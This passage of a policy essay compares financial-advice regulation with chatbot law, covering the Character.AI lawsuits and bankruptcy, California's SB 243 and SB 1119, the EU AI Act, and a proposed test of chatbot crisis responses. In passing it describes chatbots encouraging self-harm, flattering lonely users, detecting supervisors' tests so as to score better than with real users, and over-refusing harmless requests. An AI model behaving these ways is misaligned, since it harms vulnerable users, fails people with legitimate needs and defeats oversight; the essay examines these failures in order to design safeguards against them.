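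Private lawsuits can cost a provider far more. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued Character.AI in 2024, and other families then sued, claiming that its chatbots had encouraged self-harm or sent children sexual content. The company agreed to settle five of these cases in early 2026, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). It had also stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, probably because of the lawsuits and pressure from regulators.

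Lawsuits work best when the harm is serious and a family can connect it to particular conversations. An ombudsman exists for smaller claims, such as when someone loses $2,000 because an assistant misread a lease and would have to spend more than that on a lawyer.

### Whether Character.AI's claimants get paid

Winning a claim also achieves little if the provider has no money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company gave potential legal liabilities as one cause, but it would probably have been in trouble even without any lawsuits. Its computing bill alone was $56.1 million in the first eight months of the year. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month as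 of August.

After an auction on 1 December, Character.ai chose two buyers. Smirks and Pangs, a company formed in November, bid over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the intellectual property (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

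If the court approves the sale, the service will continue, but claims against it may not transfer to the buyer. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, before it raised its bid, went further and required the court to find that the buyer had no liability for anything that happened between users and chatbots before the sale (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). The final terms may differ.

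Families with unpaid claims would then share what is left of the sale money with other creditors. In a hypothetical example, if the sales raise $45 million, and bankruptcy costs and creditors with a prior right take $25 million, $20 million is left. If the remaining creditors are owed $80 million, each receives 25 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $1 million claim gets $250,000. The real figure could be higher if an insurer pays or if a claimant can also sue a richer company. It could be close to zero if creditors with a prior right take everything. Early court filings did not address how the company would treat the lawsuits.

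Finance partly solves this problem with an industry-funded compensation scheme, which pays customers of a failed British investment firm up to £85,000 each, although many London Capital & Finance customers fell outside it. A drafter could require providers of AI assistants to carry insurance or pay into a similar fund. Careful providers would object, with some reason, that they were paying for careless ones, so contributions would have to rise with a provider's record of harm. Without insurance or a fund, the rule would protect users of the richest companies best and users of a struggling start-up hardly at all.

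### Using conversations as evidence

Bad advice should be easier to detect than in finance, because many providers keep the conversations. If a provider learns that its assistant gave the wrong maximum dose for a drug during one week in March, it can search that week's conversations and warn the people who saw the answer. Few PPI lenders had recorded what their staff said. A supervisor could also require a search for one type of error across millions of conversations, whereas the FCA's best review covered 1,142 pieces of advice.

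The Character.AI sale shows why many users would rather the provider kept no records. Those records could help a family prove its case, but creditors can also sell them. Forty-two state attorneys general asked the court on 24 November to reject the sale. The data covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The attorneys general said that each chat was linked to a user's profile, that the company had given some users risk scores, and that people had confided in characters posing as therapists. The company replied that it would transfer adults' chats only so that they could keep using their accounts, and that it would not transfer any data from under-18s.

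Deleting conversations after 30 days would prevent most of that, but harm from advice about a pension or a lease may take years to appear. By then, the user might have the only copy. A compromise is to let the provider search its own systems while the conversations still exist, and give the supervisor only totals and a small sample without names. Even without names, a description of a rare illness and a small town can identify somebody.

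Providers could also keep old versions of their models. If a user complained in 2029 about advice from 2026, a tester could ask the 2026 version the same question many times and count how often it gave the bad answer, without reading other users' conversations. The user would still have to remember the question, and the answer may have depended on what they had told the assistant weeks before.

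## Checking an AI assistant law against the record

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) is a real law on which to test these lessons. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. It deals with companionship, not advice, so a provider whose chatbot told the bus driver that the 6% note was as safe as a deposit would not have breached it. But the law uses most of the same tools as financial rules: a scope, a way of sorting people, notices, a written procedure, reports and a right to sue.

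### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that respond in a human-like way, are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers. ChatGPT and Claude probably count, because people also use them for company. The law's duties apply to the "operator", meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to people in California.

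Some duties protect every user. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one. The operator must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The operator may not let a chatbot talk to anybody without maintaining a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol.

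Three more duties apply only when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, and SB 243 does not require the operator to find out anyone's age. The operator must tell the minor that they are talking to an AI. During a continuing conversation, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

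From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they have. Anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation can sue for a court order to comply, lawyers' fees, and either their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

California has already replaced SB 243's three duties towards known minors with stricter ones. Governor Newsom signed the new law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that it is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT.

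The dates don't match, however. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), doesn't delay the deletion, which should therefore take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the new duties towards children start on 1 July, so California may require neither the old reminder nor its replacement for six months. Few operators are likely to switch off their safeguards for that long, but a drafter can easily avoid such a gap by giving both changes the same date.

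### How the clauses compare with financial rules

The scope of SB 243 is better drafted than the trigger for most suitability duties, which a bank could escape by rewording a script. An operator can't escape SB 243 just by calling its companion bot a productivity tool, because that exemption covers only bots that people use solely for productivity. A court may still have to decide how much a bot must be used for companionship before the law applies.

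The age clause is much weaker. The UK's investor exemptions at least required a signed statement, but an operator that never asks about age may not know it has young users, and so may have no extra duties. An operator that checks ages takes on duties that a less careful competitor avoids. According to the official digest in GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), another California bill would have extended the duties to operators with "constructive knowledge", meaning those who should have known. Legislators moved the bill to the inactive file in August 2026.

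SB 1119 instead requires operators to determine users' ages or give everybody the protections for children. Operators will mainly rely on a signal that operating systems must send to apps from January 2027, which places each user in one of four age ranges (Miller Nash's *California Privacy Key 2025 Legislative Changes*). The signal starts with what somebody enters when creating an account, so a child can still lie. But the company that collects the answer usually earns nothing from the chatbot. Google is an exception because it makes both Android and Gemini.

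Like risk warnings, the notices are weak because users can read them and carry on. A 15-year-old who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every evening spends almost 20 hours a week with the chatbot but never sees the three-hour reminder. The notice that chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" is as vague as the "may not be appropriate" warning that ESMA criticised.

SB 1119 replaces the reminder with default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change. Like a leverage limit, these apply without the child having to do anything. But the daily limit covers only chatbots controlled by one operator, so a child who reaches it can open a competitor's app, much as some CFD traders moved to offshore brokers.

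SB 243's reporting clause could make a careless operator look safe. Suppose 10,000 users express suicidal thoughts on each of two platforms. One operator recognises 9,000 of them and refers them to a crisis line, while the other recognises and refers only 3,000. The second operator reports a third as many referrals, so a reader could conclude that its users are in less danger. The law requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts by evidence-based methods, but it limits their reports to referral numbers and protocols, so the reports omit those measurements.

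The right to sue addresses the problem of small claims not being worth bringing, which also arose in finance, by providing a $1,000 minimum and lawyers' fees. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right has drawn attention because it could produce large claims. Users still have to notice the violation, and the operator has to be able to pay. When the stricter duties towards children take effect, families will be able to claim only actual damages for breaches, without the $1,000 minimum.

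The final version of SB 243 also does nothing to limit what an operator gains from longer conversations, although comparable limits mattered a great deal in finance. California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, describes the bill's aim as addressing "emotional manipulation risks". According to BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025), an earlier version would have stopped operators from using unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use.

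In the table, "likely to recur" means SB 243 leaves the cause of the financial failure in place. "Avoidable" means SB 243 removes part of the cause, or a small change using records operators already have would remove it.

| SB 243 | Nearest financial rule | What went wrong in finance | Is the cause present? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers chatbots that can meet social needs | Duty triggered by a recommendation | Firms could reword their scripts | Partly, since a new label is not enough to escape | Avoidable |
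| Extra duties if the operator knows the user is a minor | Self-certification | Sellers profited from claims nobody checked | Yes, because operators need not ask | Likely to recur |
| AI notices and three-hour reminders | Risk warnings | Customers ignored them | Yes | Likely to recur |
| Notice that chatbots may not suit some minors | Appropriateness warnings | Vague wording | Yes | Likely to recur |
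| Maintain and publish a crisis protocol | Australia's safe harbour | Advisers did best at the steps that were easiest to document | Yes, because nobody tests the protocol | Likely to recur |
| Refer users in crisis to a helpline | None | | | No real parallel |
| Prevent sexual material for known minors | None | | | No real parallel |
| Annual report | Advisers' returns to the FCA | Returns left out the number of pension transfers | Yes, but operators have the missing figures | Avoidable |
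| Right to sue | Complaints and redress | Victims did not notice, or the firm could not pay | Partly | Avoidable |
| No limit on gains from longer use | Suitability rules that allow commission | Commission steered advice | Yes, if longer use earns more | Likely to recur |

Two clauses have no real parallel in suitability rules. One concerns users whose lives are in danger, and a financial adviser rarely has to respond to such a person within seconds. The other concerns sexual material and children. Whether an investment is suitable depends on the customer's goals, but no goal of a child's would make sexual material suitable. This clause still depends on the operator knowing the user's age, so it has the same weakness as the age clause.

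These verdicts are judgements about causes, and we have no results yet to check them against. The first reports are not due until July 2027, and they will not show how many users a chatbot failed.

### The EU's transparency duties and ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act covers far more than companions. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is an AI (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect six days earlier, delayed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 or later but left this date unchanged (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

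California requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled. The EU requires one unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, so providers have to give the notice in doubtful cases. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* calls for a narrow reading of this exception. Providers of AI companions also have to consider how obvious this is to minors, elderly people and people with disabilities, according to Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Such fines should persuade more companies to give the notice, but they won't make users more attentive to it.

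The EU's ban on harmful manipulation is older, having taken effect in February 2025 according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. It comes closer to a duty about results because it covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). An investigator therefore doesn't have to prove that the provider intended the distortion.

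But *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban applies only when all of its conditions are met. The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. If a chatbot has learned to flatter lonely people because they rate flattery highly, its provider could argue that nobody made it manipulative on purpose. The ban may work for blatant cases, but it is a poor substitute for limiting what providers gain from keeping people talking.

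### Redrafting the crisis clause

The protocol clause is the best candidate for a duty about results, because a failure can lead to a death and testers can check whether a chatbot responds properly without waiting for someone to be harmed. An earlier version of SB 1119 would have gone further, requiring operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors (CalMatters, 2026). Legislators removed that duty, and the final law relies largely on risk assessments, published policies and audits.

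A clause about results could read:

> When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, the chatbot must refer the user to a crisis service, must not encourage or assist self-harm, and must not abandon the conversation. It must meet all three requirements in at least 95% of test conversations. The operator must correct the cause of any response that encourages or assists self-harm, even if the chatbot meets the 95% threshold.

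The supervisor would pay clinicians to write a bank of 10,000 conversations and keep it secret. Twice a year, it would draw 1,000 of them at random and run them through ordinary accounts, half registered to adults and half to teenagers. In 300, the user would state the danger plainly, in another 300 they would only hint at it, and in 400 the danger would come up after at least 30 messages about something else. Two trained assessors would judge each conversation without knowing which operator it came from, and a third would settle disagreements.

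The supervisor would also run 1,000 harmless conversations, such as a student's questions about Hamlet or a joke about dying of embarrassment. The chatbot would have to answer at least 95% of these without refusing or treating them as an emergency.

Any score from a sample is uncertain. For a chatbot that truly responds properly 95% of the time, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0135

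or about 1.35 percentage points. Such a chatbot would normally pass between 937 and 963 of the 1,000 crisis conversations. An operator whose chatbot passes 964 or more has therefore clearly met the standard, and one whose chatbot passes 936 or fewer has clearly failed. For scores in between, the supervisor would run another 3,000 conversations, which reduces the margin to about 0.7 points, and decide by whether the total reaches 95%. It would treat the harmless conversations in the same way.

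This calculation works only if the conversations are independent. If clinicians wrote 50 stories and reworded each one 20 times, the margin could be as wide as six points. An average can also hide a weakness in one group. A chatbot could reach 95% by passing all 600 plain and hinted cases but only 350 of the 400 long ones, so the supervisor should set a minimum of, say, 90% for each group.

The 95% standard is a choice, and some people will find it too low for a matter of life and death. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 had responded as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI set and marked that test itself, but judging by the results, 95% was probably a demanding standard at the time. A supervisor could raise it as models improve. No test can prove that a chatbot is completely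 safe. Even if none of 1,000 responses encouraged self-harm, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

After a first failure, the supervisor would publish the result and give the operator 30 days to fix the chatbot and have it retested. After a second failure, the operator would pay a daily penalty, larger than its gain from delay, until the chatbot passed. The penalty wouldn't have to be enormous, because regular testing would be very likely to catch failures. Passing should not protect an operator from lawsuits, or the test would become another safe harbour.

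### What the test would cost and how firms could game it

Most of the cost is human labour. If two assessors each spend ten minutes on each of the 2,000 conversations and earn $60 an hour, one test costs $40,000. Writing the bank of test conversations at $50 each would cost another $500,000, which all operators could share. Running the conversations would add little, judging by how cheap the audit of language models' investment advice was.

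Such costs would burden a start-up far more than OpenAI. SB 1119 exempts operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its audits until 2032, which would almost certainly have covered Character.AI. An audit fee based on revenue would help small companies without exempting their products from audits.

An operator could most easily game the crisis test by attaching a helpline number to every answer, but assessors would catch this if they counted unnecessary referrals in the harmless conversations as failures. A model might also learn to recognise the supervisor's tests, whether or not the operator intended it. Testing with older accounts and new conversations would make this harder. The supervisor could also require the operator to have a random sample of real crisis conversations marked by the same rules, and to hand over only the totals. If the chatbot did much better in tests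 than with real users, the supervisor would know to investigate.

An operator could also pass the test and then release a worse model. SB 1119 requires a new risk assessment after a "substantial modification", but operators will initially decide what is substantial. Unannounced tests after major updates would be safer.

Operators can also avoid most of SB 1119's duties by banning children, since those duties apply only to operators that allow child users. An operator that bans children mainly has to check ages and publish how it does so. An effective ban protects children from that chatbot, but if the checks are poor, the children who get through are treated as adults, without most of the protections designed for them. The supervisor should therefore test how easily a child can get past the checks.

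### The case against the comparison

Critics could fairly object that suitability rules were built for a much narrower activity than chatbot use. Someone might ask a chatbot in one evening to practise Spanish, help with a tax form and listen to them talk about a funeral. A financial product either fits a customer's goals or doesn't, but the same conversation can comfort one lonely person and make another more isolated, so a file review couldn't establish what share of chatbot friendships is suitable.

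This is a strong argument against a general suitability duty for assistants. It is weaker against duties tied to a particular event, such as a message about suicide or a child's claim to be an adult, because people can largely agree on which responses are bad.

Many of the harms also can't be measured in money. A bank can repay the driver €19,200, but compensation can't undo a death. A suicide usually has several causes, so a court may struggle to decide how much a chatbot contributed. The lessons about fines and redress therefore apply less well than those about warnings and paperwork, and preventing harm matters more than it does in finance.

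The privacy objection is more serious than it was for investors, because conversations with a companion chatbot may reveal depression, sexuality or abuse at home. SB 1119 adds to the problem by requiring operators to keep some conversations about self-harm for at least three years. If a child is in imminent danger, the operator may alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this would risk serious harm to the child. The operator can instead offer a direct connection to a helpline. Still, a teenager who expects an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one with no safeguards.

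When many services share one age check, each has to collect less data. In CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), a coalition of business groups welcomed using the operating system's age signal because companies would not have to build a second verification system. It also complained that SB 1119 overlaps with SB 243, which was only months old.

Heavy duties may also cut off useful help. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. The chatbot could still tell a 16-year-old who asks about a lump on the neck to see a doctor this week, but a cautious operator may have it refuse to discuss the subject at all.

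This last objection relies on the comparison with finance, because the best evidence for it is what happened to small savers when advice became more expensive to provide. In finance, a stricter duty also improved the advice that remained, and nobody has yet measured either effect for chatbots. The half of the redrafted test made up of harmless requests would measure part of the downside by counting how often a chatbot refused someone who only wanted help with Hamlet.
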